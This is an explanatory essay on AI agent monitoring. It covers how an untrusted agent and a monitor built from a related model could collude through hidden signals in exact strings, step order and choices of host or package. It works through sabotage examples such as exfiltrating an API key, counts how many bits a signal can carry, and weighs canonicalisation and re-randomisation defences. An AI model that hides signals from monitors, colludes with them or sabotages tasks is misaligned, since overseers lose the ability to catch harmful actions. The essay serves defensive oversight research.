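# Exact strings in AI agent transcripts: keeping the evidence a monitor needs while removing hidden signals

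## Monitors, agent transcripts and the strings that must stay exact

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. This model is called the policy. It reads the task, then reasons in text, issues commands and reads what the tools return until it stops. The reasoning, commands and tool outputs make up the transcript. People can read transcripts, but slowly and not very well. In *SHADE-Arena*, Kutasov, Sun and colleagues gave human annotators 32 transcripts from simulated office tasks, 20 of which contained a sabotage attempt. The annotators spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript and told harmful from harmless less reliably than the best AI models did.

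Developers use monitors, which are models or programs that read an agent's transcript and judge whether an action in it is harmful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as typical to have one frontier agent review another, alongside ordinary network security. Some monitors read the actions (tool calls and their outputs), some read the reasoning, and some read both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Much of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, monitors at frontier AI companies flag suspicious activity among completed actions, and human reviewers then examine it. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has several layers, starting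 with probes on a model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent and finally people.

### An example transcript

Suppose an employee asks an agent to fetch a price list, check it, summarise it and post the summary to the company's reporting service. The agent checks the list by computing its hash, or digest, which is a fixed-length fingerprint of the file's contents, and comparing it with the correct digest announced by the publisher. The company owns the domain example.com and the network addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. Without the agent's reasoning, the transcript might run as follows.

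```
1  command  pip install example-csv
2  output   Successfully installed example-csv-2.1
3  command  curl -o /tmp/prices.csv https://files.example.com/prices.csv
4  command  sha256sum /tmp/prices.csv
5  output   9f2c...e08b  /tmp/prices.csv
6  command  python summarise.py /tmp/prices.csv /tmp/summary-4471.json
7  command  curl -H "Authorization: Bearer rpt-EXAMPLE-7"
              -d @/tmp/summary-4471.json https://192.0.2.40/reports
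8  output   201 Created
```

(The digest is shortened; a full one of this type has 64 hexadecimal digits. Internet standards reserve these domains and addresses for examples, so they belong to no real company.)

Line 1 installs a package (a bundle of other people's code) for reading tables. Line 3 downloads the price list into a temporary directory, and lines 4 and 5 compute the list's digest. Line 6 writes the summary to a temporary file. Line 7 sends that file to the reporting service, with a token that proves the agent is allowed to post there.

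Nothing here is harmful. But if example.com in line 3 were changed to example.net, which the company does not own, the agent would take its data from a stranger. If the address in line 7 were changed to an outside one, the agent would send the summary and a working token out of the company. In both cases, the commands, their order and the agent's stated purpose would stay the same.

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring of actions alone as a minimum level of oversight, which holds when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. In a transcript like this one, the incriminating part may be a single string. Strings also let a monitor check the agent's account of itself against facts that the account can't change, such as whether an address is outside the company's range. Kutasov and colleagues found that even strong monitors sometimes believed a plainly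 false story that justified an attack.

### Why the monitor might not be on the overseer's side

A monitor has to understand what the agent is doing, which pushes developers towards their most capable models. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators test six claims, including "The monitors are trusted", which suggests that this trust shouldn't be assumed.

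A model is untrusted if it might knowingly work against its overseers. If the policy is untrusted, a monitor made from the same model or a close relative is also hard to trust. The two could collude, with the policy taking a harmful action and leaving a signal in the transcript, and the monitor recognising the signal and approving the action. The transcript would then be a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

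*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes strategic collusion as a hypothesis from earlier work and measures a different effect. Ten models rated code patches, computer actions and other outputs. They tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn of a conversation than when it appeared in a fresh prompt. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction planted in material that the agent reads. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced, and explicitly telling the model that it had written the patch did not cause it. Khullar and colleagues think the bias is unlikely to have the same cause as collusion, and their experiments required no deliberate signal, but the practical result is similar because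 the monitor is more lenient towards actions in its own earlier turns.

Mathew et al. (2025) showed in experiments that hidden communication between language models can arise without anyone intending it, when training rewards the wrong thing. Such signalling is therefore plausible, but the experiments do not show that a deployed monitor has ever let an action pass because of a signal.

A short program that compares host names with a list can't collude with an agent, so it can safely read every string unchanged. A monitor capable enough to judge a whole transcript is also capable enough to notice a pattern in it, and so could respond to a hidden signal.

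### Why rewording works on prose and fails on strings

In prose, a signal can hide in the choice between wordings. An agent may write that a file "has arrived" or that the download "is complete", and a reader who knew the code could learn something from the choice. Paraphrasing, or rewriting text in other words with the same meaning, means the agent no longer controls the final wording. *Preventing language models from hiding their reasoning*, an early statement of this idea, suggests having trusted, less capable models paraphrase a capable model's outputs before other copies of that model see them, and reports that this is an effective defence. Mathew et al. later found that paraphrasing was not fully effective against the hidden communication that had emerged in their training runs.

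But even a perfect paraphrase preserves meaning, and the policy can signal through its choice of meaning. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) credits Motwani and colleagues with a bound on how much hidden information can survive ideal paraphrasing. The bound is the semantic entropy of the message, roughly the spread of meanings the policy might have expressed. In *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues trained models to signal through their actions, such as which algorithm they wrote, and paraphrasing did not remove the signal in any case they could measure.

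An exact string is a URL, IP address, file path, hash, package name or credential whose function depends on its precise characters. In line 3 of the example, a paraphraser can turn "I will now fetch the price list" into "Next I download the prices", but it cannot reword `https://files.example.com/prices.csv` in the same way. A reworded URL leads to another page or to none, and a reworded hash matches no file. If the paraphraser leaves the URL alone, any choice the policy made in it reaches the monitor intact. If it replaces the URL with "a file server", it removes that choice, but the monitor can no longer tell whether the address was on example.com or example.net.

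Commands consist largely of strings that must stay exact. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the structured parameters of tool calls, along with reasoning and formatted text, as places with ample room for coordination signals. That claim is about channels in general. The room in a single URL or file name depends on how many others would have worked equally well, so measuring it requires counting those alternatives.

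### What each kind of string proves

The table pairs one string of each kind from the example with a replacement that would make the same line harmful, or at least a reason to stop.

| Kind | Harmless | Harmful | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | `https://files.example.com/prices.csv` | `https://files.example.net/prices.csv` | Who controls the host |
| IP address | `192.0.2.40` | `203.0.113.40` | Whether the address lies in the company's range |
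| File path | `/tmp/summary-4471.json` | `/var/www/html/summary-4471.json` | Which directory receives the file; here, one whose contents a web server publishes |
| Hash | `9f2c...e08b` | `41d0...77ac` | Whether the digest equals the publisher's |
| Package name | `example-csv` | `exmaple-csv` | Whether the name is the known one or a near miss |
| Credential | `rpt-EXAMPLE-7`, which can only post reports | `adm-EXAMPLE-7`, an administrator's token | What the credential permits, and where the agent sends it |

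Most of the evidence in a URL is in the host, which is easy to misread. The right-hand end of the host identifies the owner, so `files.example.com.example.net` belongs to whoever owns example.net, even though it also contains example.com. The rest of the URL can matter too. A company may keep public price lists and salary records on the same server, in which case only the path after the host distinguishes them.

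An IP address contains no readable name, so the useful evidence is which range it belongs to. A program can check this by arithmetic once someone has supplied the ranges. A file path can be misleading because two dots mean "go up one directory". The path `/tmp/build/../../etc/hosts` starts in the temporary directory but leads to a system configuration file, so a monitor that reads only the beginning will misidentify the location.

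Unlike all of these, the hash means nothing by itself. A monitor can learn from it only by comparing it with another hash. In line 5, `41d0...77ac` is harmful only because it differs from the publisher's digest and the agent continues anyway. The source of the expected digest also matters, because an agent that types it into a check itself can type the digest of a tampered file, and the check will pass.

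Package names are the one case where a string's similarity to a familiar one is a warning sign. Installing a package generally runs its code, and attackers publish malicious packages under misspellings of popular names. The name `exmaple-csv` is suspicious because `example-csv` exists. If a name resembled no other, the concern would instead be whether the package has any history. A rewriter that corrected the spelling before the transcript reached the monitor would remove the warning sign, which is about the most harmful change it could make here.

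A monitor checking credentials needs to know both what was sent and where it went, since a harmless token becomes harmful at the wrong destination. One task in Kutasov and colleagues' collection asks the agent to email meeting attendees about an agenda, with a covert side task of emailing an API key (here, a secret that gives access to a payment service) to an outside address. Because the main task also requires sending email, the evidence of the side task is that the message contains a key and goes to a stranger. In some runs the agent made up a key instead of finding the real one. The summary "The agent emailed an API key" would fit both cases, and only a comparison with the stored key can distinguish them. A program can make that comparison and give the monitor the result without revealing the secret.

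### Where the freedom comes from

Strings are equivalent if they would serve the agent's task equally well, even if they name different things. The policy gets the freedom to choose among equivalent strings in three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

One is spelling. Host names ignore case, so `FILES.example.com` reaches the same server as `files.example.com`. Similarly, the path `/tmp/./prices.csv` opens the same file as `/tmp/prices.csv`. The choice of spelling doesn't change which server or file the agent reaches, so converting every spelling to a single canonical form loses almost nothing, provided the conversion is correct.

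Signals are harder to remove when they are hidden in the agent's choice of host, package or address rather than in spelling. Suppose that `mirror.example.com` holds an identical copy of the price list, that several packages read tables as well as `example-csv` does, and that the reporting service answers at both 192.0.2.40 and 192.0.2.41. These are different machines and different pieces of software, so no rule about spelling can merge them. The monitor also often has to judge the choice itself, such as whether the agent used a company mirror or an outside one, or a well-known package or an obscure one. The characters that could carry a signal are then also the evidence the monitor needs.

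Agents often invent names for temporary files, test accounts and branches of code, and they invent passwords too. The agent chose the name `summary-4471.json` freely. The four digits alone allowed 10,000 different names, a little over 13 bits of choice, and a longer name would have allowed far more. Hardly anything outside the task depends on an invented name, so an alias, a neutral label such as FILE_1 used throughout the transcript, can often replace it with little loss. The same is not true of the directory, as the table showed.

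Whether a string needs treatment depends on where it first entered the transcript, so tool outputs cannot all go through untouched. Many of their strings do come from the environment, such as the digest in line 5, which a program produced, and the "201 Created" in line 8, which a server returned. But line 2, also an output, repeats the package name that the policy typed in line 1, and line 5 repeats a path from line 4.

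Knowing where a string came from does not settle whether the policy influenced it. When an agent opens one of twenty files in a directory listing, the environment supplied all the names, but the policy chose among them. The policy cannot control a digest of the publisher's price list, but it can change a digest of the agent's own summary by changing any character in that summary. Agents can also alter a supplied string unintentionally. Kutasov and colleagues mention agents that copied an API key incorrectly. Trusted code, meaning ordinary software that the policy cannot influence, can compare the copy with the original and report the mismatch. A model that rewrites the transcript might instead silently correct the error or add another.

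### Two demands on a remedy

Any treatment of the strings must preserve the evidence, so that every fact in the last column of the table still reaches the monitor correctly. Monitors have little accuracy to lose. Even with every string available, the best one that Kutasov and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro (since superseded), would have wrongly flagged more than a fifth of harmless transcripts at a setting that caught 80% of the sabotage.

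The treatment also has to remove the policy's choice among equivalent strings. If two transcripts differ only in that choice, the monitor should see the same text for both. The residual choice is whatever the policy can still vary in the text the monitor sees, measured in bits.

Each demand is easy to meet alone, since showing the raw transcript keeps all the evidence and blanking every string removes any choice of string that could carry a hidden signal. A compromise is to show the monitor evidence attributes, which are facts relevant to harm that trusted code computes about a string. In line 7, "inside the company network" would replace the address. The monitor could then no longer tell 192.0.2.40 from 192.0.2.41, which is the desired result if both machines run the reporting service. But if the second machine runs the payroll, the substitution could hide a theft. Whoever writes the rules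 therefore has to decide which strings are equivalent before the agent starts work, based on what could go wrong with each.

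## Formal results on how much a choice between equivalent strings can signal

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes how a program can hide data in a message it has to send. In its example, a customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's files and messages is not enough, because the owner has to receive a copy of the bill and the program can encode data in the exact amount. If $41.16, $41.17 and $41.18 would all look plausible, the program can use the last digit to signal something about the customer.

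Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) To remove the leak, the customer has to determine the bill, a principle Lampson called masking. The owner publishes the prices, the customer or a trusted intermediary works out the amount, and the service can only take the job or refuse it. The service could still signal by refusing, but it would lose the job.

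For an AI agent, the policy is the service, the monitor is the owner and the transcript is the bill. The transcript has to reach the monitor, and the policy decides part of what is in it. With masking, trusted code would make those decisions instead. In the example transcript, it would name the summary file itself rather than let the policy pick `summary-4471.json`. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the easier option of limiting how much the channel can carry, which requires a way to measure that amount.

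### Simmons and the missile silos

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The system's messages had to carry digital signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge.

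According to ScienceBlogs (2018), trucks would move 100 missiles and some dummies between the silos, so that any knowledge of their positions would soon be out of date. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", together with a checksum from a cryptographic module that the Soviets had built. Simmons, who worked at Sandia, a contractor for the hardware, noticed that the module could put additional information into the checksum. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so a very small leak could have defeated the purpose of moving the missiles. A reader of ScienceBlogs doubted whether Simmons had remembered the treaty and the type of missile correctly, but the cryptographic problem doesn't depend on either.

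*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) restates the general result from 1984. Suppose a message carries some content and r bits of authentication, which the receiver expects and uses to recognise a genuine message. The sender and receiver can secretly use l of these bits for a hidden message, as long as l is less than r. This leaves the content unchanged but reduces protection against forgery from r bits to r − l.

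In one of Simmons's examples, the sender appends 16 zeros to a 48-bit number and encrypts the result. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages, 2⁴⁸ decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a forger who guesses succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. If each message instead has two valid encrypted versions, the receiver, who can tell them apart, learns one extra bit. The country that hosts the equipment holds a decryption key, but under that key both versions decrypt to exactly the content it expected. The second version doubles the number of acceptable encrypted messages to 2⁴⁹, so a forger succeeds once in 32,768 attempts, which corresponds to 15 bits of authentication, down from 16.

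The host's check fails because it covers only the message's meaning. The sender hides the bit in the choice between two messages with the same meaning. An overseer who confirms that a URL returned the right price list is making the same kind of check.

Simmons found that two digital signature schemes of the time could carry much more hidden information. They transmitted three bits for every bit of content, and one of the three served no purpose, so a sender could hide as many bits as it sent openly. In the later history, Simmons extends the warning to any redundant information that a designer adds for signatures, authentication or error correction. An agent's transcript contains a lot of such information, including signed requests and randomly generated identifiers. The digest of a fixed file is safer because each file has only one digest.

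### Counting the choices

If a policy can pick any of n equivalent strings, and honest policies are equally likely to pick each of them, the choice can carry at most log₂(n) bits. This is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one string among n. Two independent choices with n₁ and n₂ options have n₁ × n₂ combinations, so together they can carry at most log₂(n₁ × n₂) = log₂(n₁) + log₂(n₂) bits.

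The order of steps can carry information too. If k steps can go in any order, there are k! possible orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), and choosing one of them can carry log₂(k!) bits. Five downloads that don't depend on each other allow 120 orders, or 6.9 bits. Ten allow 3,628,800 orders, or 21.8 bits.

The table applies this to the example transcript. It assumes that four packages can read the price list, two company hosts serve the list, and the reporting service can be reached at two addresses.

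| Free choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in `summary-4471.json` | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Capital or small letters in `example.com` | 1,024 | 10 |
| Package for reading tables | 4 | 2 |
| When to install the package | 3 | 1.6 |
| Host for the price list | 2 | 1 |
| Address of the reporting service | 2 | 1 |
| All together | about 490 million | 28.9 |

The installation, the download and the digest check can happen in three orders rather than 3! = 6, because the agent can't check a file before downloading it. The number of possible spellings also depends on the choice of host. Each letter can be lowercase or a capital, so the five letters of `files` allow 2⁵ spellings and the six letters of `mirror` allow 2⁶. Together, host and spelling allow 2⁵ + 2⁶ = 96 options, or 6.6 bits instead of the 1 bit in the table.

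Most of the 28.9 bits are easy to remove. Writing `example.com` in lowercase removes 10, and letting trusted code name the file removes another 13.3. If trusted code also shows independent steps in a standard order, 16 combinations remain, or 4 bits. Those 4 bits come from the choice of package, host and address, which are the strings a monitor has reason to inspect.

*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) reaches the same bound through data compression. (Steganography means hiding a message inside another that looks innocent.) A lossy compression program can keep just one representative of each class of equivalent messages, while a lossless program must also record which message the writer used. The difference between the two compressed sizes is the most information that the choice could have carried. One of the paper's examples is close to the ordering of an agent's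 steps. Programmers choose arbitrarily the order in which code saves and restores values, and IBM used these "birthmarks" in court to show that others had copied its software.

Anderson and Petitcolas stress that this is only an upper bound. It doesn't measure how much a sender could hide undetected, which depends on how honest senders behave.

### Why rare strings matter

Honest agents don't choose evenly among equivalent strings. Suppose they install `example-csv` in 97% of runs and each of the other three packages in 1%. To look normal over many runs, a policy's choices have to match those frequencies. Each choice then carries an average of 0.24 bits of information, compared with 2 bits if the four packages were equally likely. This average is the entropy of the choice, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the options, where p is the probability of each. The choice of capitalization in host names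 would lose even more of its capacity, since hardly any honest agent writes `eXamPLe.com`.

Entropy is an average, so low entropy doesn't stop a policy from occasionally signalling with a rare option. If a policy misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, and each time picks a package it otherwise picks 1% of the time, that package's frequency rises only to about 1.1%. An auditor who already knew which package to count would need about 40,000 runs to see a difference of two standard deviations, and by then the policy would have misbehaved about 40 times. Spellings and packages that almost never appear therefore need standardising as well as the strings that honest agents vary a lot, unless their rarity is itself evidence of harm, as with a misspelled package name.

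### Signals that no test can find

In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that an auditor in general has no better test than counting. They used Simmons's story of two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. The warden can sample any number of honest letters before judging whether the prisoners' letters hide anything. Even so, prisoners who share a secret key can hide messages so well that no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing.

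The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. A test that could always find hidden messages would therefore mean that much of cryptography was broken. Hopper and colleagues also proved the converse, that if undetectable steganography exists then so do one-way functions.

Each block of communication must also be unpredictable. Its min-entropy must be above 1 bit, so no single version of the block can have a probability of one half or more. The choice of package alone doesn't meet this requirement, because honest agents pick `example-csv` 97% of the time. But a block can span several messages. If an agent makes 23 independent choices that are each this predictable, the probability that it makes the usual choice every time is just below one half. A long task can easily include that many choices.

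There are two reasons to be careful when applying the theorem to language models. First, it assumes that the sender can draw repeatedly and independently from the distribution of honest messages. Hopper and colleagues admit that a person may be unable to do this and that a real warden would exploit that weakness. A language model comes closer, since it can generate several continuations of the same text. Second, the theorem is about an algorithm that people designed, and it does not show that a model would discover such an algorithm or carry it out correctly during a task.

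Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* later gave protocols for two parties who have never met or exchanged a secret, so a policy and a monitor would not need to agree on a secret key beforehand.

A warden can destroy a hidden message without being able to find it. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who replaced every letter with a fresh sample of honest correspondence would erase anything hidden in it, and they must rule this out to prove that a message survives tampering. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a smaller, wartime-style intervention in which a censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

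Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that a warden who understands the messages as well as the prisoners do can replace the redundant part of each message with noise, provided that part separates cleanly from the information. The main question for any treatment of strings in a transcript is whether their redundant part can be separated from the information this cleanly.

### The two demands stated exactly

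Let x and y be two transcripts, and let f be the treatment, so that f(x) is what the monitor sees when the agent produces x. Write x ~ y if the transcripts differ only in the policy's choice among equivalent strings. Let v(x) be the correct verdict on x, either harmful or harmless. The two demands on a treatment are then:

- **Removal:** if x ~ y, then f(x) = f(y).
- **Preservation:** if v(x) ≠ v(y), then f(x) ≠ f(y).

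If the treatment uses random numbers, removal requires f(x) and f(y) to have the same probability distribution, and preservation requires that the monitor can reliably tell them apart.

A treatment can keep the evidence a monitor needs and remove hidden signals only if equivalent transcripts always have the same correct verdict, that is, if x ~ y implies v(x) = v(y).

When keeping the evidence and removing hidden signals don't conflict, a range of treatments can do both. The most detailed shows a single representative of each class of equivalent transcripts, as Anderson and Petitcolas's lossy compression would. The least detailed shows only the correct verdict, v(x), but a program that could compute it would make the monitor unnecessary. Showing an evidence attribute, such as "inside the company network", falls between the two. Network engineers have a similar idea called minimal requisite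 fidelity, which means keeping only as much detail in traffic as its honest users need.

Under the same definitions, the residual choice is at most log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of different views that result from applying f to every transcript that would serve the task equally well. The residual choice is a property of the treatment, whereas the "steganographic gap" in experiments with language models compares how useful a text is to readers who can and cannot decode a signal in it.

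The definitions apply to whole transcripts because a program that treats each string separately could remove every choice of spelling and still leave the order of ten downloads unchanged, and that order can carry 21.8 bits.

Whoever lists the equivalent strings can merge too few or too many. If they overlook that two packages do the same job, the agent can still signal one bit by choosing between them. If they merge strings that aren't equivalent, as in the earlier payroll example, the monitor may miss a theft.

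### Leaving only one acceptable output

Cryptographers have two ways of achieving removal. One is to arrange matters so that the sender has only one acceptable message at each step.

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) shows how to prevent undetectable hidden signals in games such as poker, played over a network without a trusted dealer. The players' computers have to exchange encrypted messages to deal the cards, and secure encryption needs randomness, in which cheats can hide signals. The players therefore make all their random choices before the deal, when nobody has any cards to reveal, partly by passing each other numbers in sealed envelopes. After that, those numbers and a player's moves determine every message the player's computer sends. The other players can't predict the message, but they can verify that it is the only correct one, and they abandon the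 game if it isn't.

Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues do without the envelopes in *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*. Their motivating example is a malware-infected government computer that leaks secrets through its ordinary traffic. Each party publishes one message in advance, which fixes its later randomness, and at least one party must be honest at that stage. The paper proves that if both are dishonest from the start, the method can't work except for trivially easy problems. A policy and a monitor that collude are both dishonest in this sense, so something outside them has to fix their choices.

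Abdolmaleki and colleagues also define a test for whether a protocol removes hidden signals. A sender receives a random bit and tries to convey it to a receiver, who guesses the bit. The protocol passes if the probability that the receiver guesses correctly and an observer accepts the conversation is at most negligibly above one half. They prove that a protocol passes if, in practice, the parties can produce only one conversation that the observer will accept.

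The same remedy appears in work on encryption software. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) consider an agency that secretly replaces encryption software with a version whose output looks normal to users but reveals their messages to the agency. The attack works on any scheme that makes real use of randomness. Their defence is a deterministic scheme that uses a counter, so each message has only one correct encryption at each position in the sequence.

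These cryptographers try hard to avoid relying on a trusted party. An agent's developer has an easier job, because the developer can use trusted code as that party. The code can issue file names in sequence, convert host names to lowercase and tell the agent to use the first company host on a list. If that host is down, the agent must be allowed to use the second. A policy could then signal by falsely reporting that the first host is down, so the trusted code would have to check that host's status.

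### Overwriting the choice

The alternative is to let the sender choose and then replace the choice with a random one. *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls*, by Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, studies a machine that sits between a possibly corrupt computer and the outside world and modifies the messages passing through. With suitable encryption, this reverse firewall can replace an encrypted message with a random encryption of the same message, without being able to read it. The recipient can still decrypt the message, but any pattern that the corrupt computer put into the encryption is gone. Dodis, Magri and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to secure messaging, where security analyses usually assume that honest users' devices work as intended.

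For the file name in the example, trusted code would replace 4471 with four random digits. The monitor would still see a plausible name but could learn nothing from the digits about the policy's choice. Hosts are more awkward to randomize, because if the treatment picked between `files` and `mirror` at random, the monitor's view would name the wrong machine about half the time. This would not affect the verdict if the machines were equivalent, but anyone who later compared the view with server logs would find discrepancies.

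Dodis and colleagues emphasise that a reverse firewall needs no special trust. It shares no secrets with the user, and the underlying protocol is secure without it, so a corrupt firewall can do no more damage than an attacker on the network. Users can also place several in a row, and only one has to work correctly. A program that rewrites transcripts has none of these advantages. URLs lack the mathematical structure that lets a firewall change an encrypted message without reading it, so the program has to read the strings and determine which are equivalent. If someone corrupts it, it can delete evidence or add its own signals.

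Strings that depend on each other are also harder to replace, and Dodis and colleagues describe a close parallel in encryption. Senders usually encrypt a long message with a fast method under a random key, and send the key by a slower method. A firewall can re-randomise the part that carries the key, but a corrupt computer may have chosen a bad key, and replacing that key would mean converting the whole message to match. Dodis and colleagues prove that no fast method allows this. In a transcript the conversion is possible but laborious. New digits for the summary file in line 6 must also appear in line 7 and in any later command or directory listing that mentions the file, because a single occurrence that the program misses would reveal the original digits.

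The two methods can also be combined. In their protocol against active attackers, Dodis and colleagues let the firewall re-randomise the key exchange, but they use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, because otherwise the signatures could become a hidden channel.

### Choices that are also evidence

Suppose that a site at example.net, which the company doesn't own, also has a correct copy of the price list. The two URLs are equivalent because the agent could do its task equally well with either copy. But the monitor needs evidence of whether the agent used a site the company doesn't own. Here x ~ y and v(x) ≠ v(y), so no treatment can both hide the choice between the URLs and keep the evidence. If a policy can complete the task in ways that lead to k different values of v, any treatment that keeps this evidence leaves the policy at least log₂(k) bits of choice.

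Lepinski and colleagues accept the same limit in poker. A player who may replace any combination of five cards has 32 options, and an accomplice may learn something about the hand from which cards the player replaces. Bets can also convey information. These moves are part of the game, so no protocol could or should remove them, and the theorem guarantees only that the protocol adds no further means of communicating.

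However, to signal through real evidence, the policy must take the action that the evidence describes. To make trusted code report "outside the company network", it must actually contact an outside machine. A simple program or a human reviewer can detect this contact even if the monitor ignores it.

Evidence with many harmless values is a greater concern because the policy can signal with it without penalty. If the monitor sees the age of each package in years, and the agent can choose among packages aged one to eight, the age alone carries 3 bits without any wrongdoing. Showing only whether the package is at least a year old would reduce this to zero, since all eight qualify. An attribute should therefore make no more distinctions than the monitor needs to reach a verdict. But people have to decide in advance which distinctions to keep, and a monitor investigating an unusual case may need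 the exact age.

Even with a perfect treatment of strings, a policy could still signal through its choice of actions, such as which algorithm to write. Krzyzanowski and colleagues' models were able to signal this way.

### Whether a single bit is enough

Lampson's less demanding option, limiting the channel, assumes that less leakage means less harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that this assumption fails when the sender and receiver are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what is worth communicating. Unlike an ordinary program, a strategic sender limited to one bit can work out which fact in a customer's record would be most damaging to leak, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and use the bit to send it.

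The two parties also need to agree on what the bit refers to. Schroeder de Witt suggests that they can do this without communicating if they share enough background knowledge for the same fact to stand out to both. On this view, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of the following is true:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
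- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could communicate.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers had already studied leaks in terms of their value to an attacker. The new claim is that strategic parties can choose which fact to leak, so designers cannot fix that fact's value beforehand. The argument is conceptual. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settle on the same conventions in coordination games, but describes some of the support as preliminary.

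Lampson's customer worries about losing data, which may amount to many bits, but influencing a monitor's verdict can take very few. If the monitor can only pass or flag an action, a signal from the policy needs at most one bit, to indicate whether to pass it. If one action in a thousand is to get special treatment, the signal has an entropy of only 0.011 bits per action. A single free choice between two equally common hosts can carry nearly ninety times as much. Reducing the residual choice in the example from 28.9 bits to 1 would therefore not satisfy the capacity condition.

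A developer also can't rely on the sender not being strategic, since an untrusted policy is by definition one that might be. Shared knowledge is harder to judge. A policy and a monitor made from the same model have almost all their knowledge in common, but nothing about the name `mirror` suggests "approve this", and a choice between two ordinary hosts gives them little to settle on as a signal. Among millions of possible file names, some are bound to look more like one. Removing options plausibly makes agreement harder even before the capacity reaches zero, although the formal results don't establish this.

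Having fewer bits also makes collusion easier to catch, because fewer bits are easier to match by chance. Diverting bits in Simmons's scheme made forgery easier for the same reason. With b bits of residual choice and equally common options, an unrelated harmful transcript will contain the signal by accident with probability 2⁻ᵇ. Overseers can make such transcripts themselves and count how many the monitor passes. Suppose that the monitor normally misses 20% of sabotage, like the best one in Kutasov and colleagues' tests at the setting described earlier, but also passes everything that contains the signal. It would miss 60% of the overseers' transcripts if b is 1, 30% if b is 3 and 20.1% if b is 10, where the collusion would be practically undetectable from the results.

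This calculation assumes that the monitor can't recognise the planted transcripts in some other way, and b must include every free choice in the transcript, however small. Schroeder de Witt expects tests in which overseers pose as a collaborator to fail once agents can authenticate their hidden messages. But authentication also takes bits, so if a treatment leaves only one or two, the policy could do very little to prove to the monitor that a signal was genuine.

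## Evidence from technical standards on giving each string one spelling

Adding noise to a photograph can destroy a hidden message and still leave the same picture, but it would ruin an IP address. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) therefore distinguishes "unstructured carriers", such as images, from "structured carriers", such as network packets, where a specification defines what each part means. With a structured carrier, a programmer can look up which parts the recipient ignores and overwrite only those.

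Fisk and colleagues introduced minimal requisite fidelity, which means removing hidden signals by keeping only the detail that honest users need. The specification determines how much detail a packet needs, but the amount an image needs depends on what people can see, so it cannot be fixed exactly.

They built this idea into an active warden, a program in a firewall that alters messages as they pass. (A passive warden only inspects them.) *Analyzing Network-Aware Active Wardens in IPv6*, by Lewandowski, Lucena and Chapin, describes the warden as altering all traffic on the assumption that any packet may hide something, so it never has to detect a signal. For example, it sets to zero the padding bits that extend a packet's header to a multiple of 32 bits, which receivers ignore. The receiver gets zeros whatever the sender wrote there, so the padding has only one possible value and carries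 log₂(1) = 0 bits of information.

This is why Fisk and colleagues can claim complete removal for certain channels. A Los Alamos National Laboratory web page about the same model says that a warden can completely eliminate any covert channel in a structured carrier. The argument supports only the narrower claim, because the sender also chooses a packet's destination, and a warden that overwrote it would misdirect the packet.

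Murdoch and Lewis, in *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP*, agree that an active warden can remove most or all of the signals hidden in packet headers. They expect it to have difficulty with content such as JPEG images, and they warn that filtering can slow the network and require a lot of memory. However, Lewandowski and colleagues measured only about 3% more round-trip time with their own warden. URLs and file paths, like images, are part of the content of network traffic, but they follow strict rules, so Fisk and colleagues' reasoning applies to them too.

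Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, rewrite traffic for a different reason. An attacker can evade a monitor if the monitor and the destination computer interpret an ambiguous packet differently. Their "traffic normalizer" removes the ambiguity before either receives the packet. They state how each change affects the packet's meaning, and their entry for padding reads "None, field is explicitly ignored".

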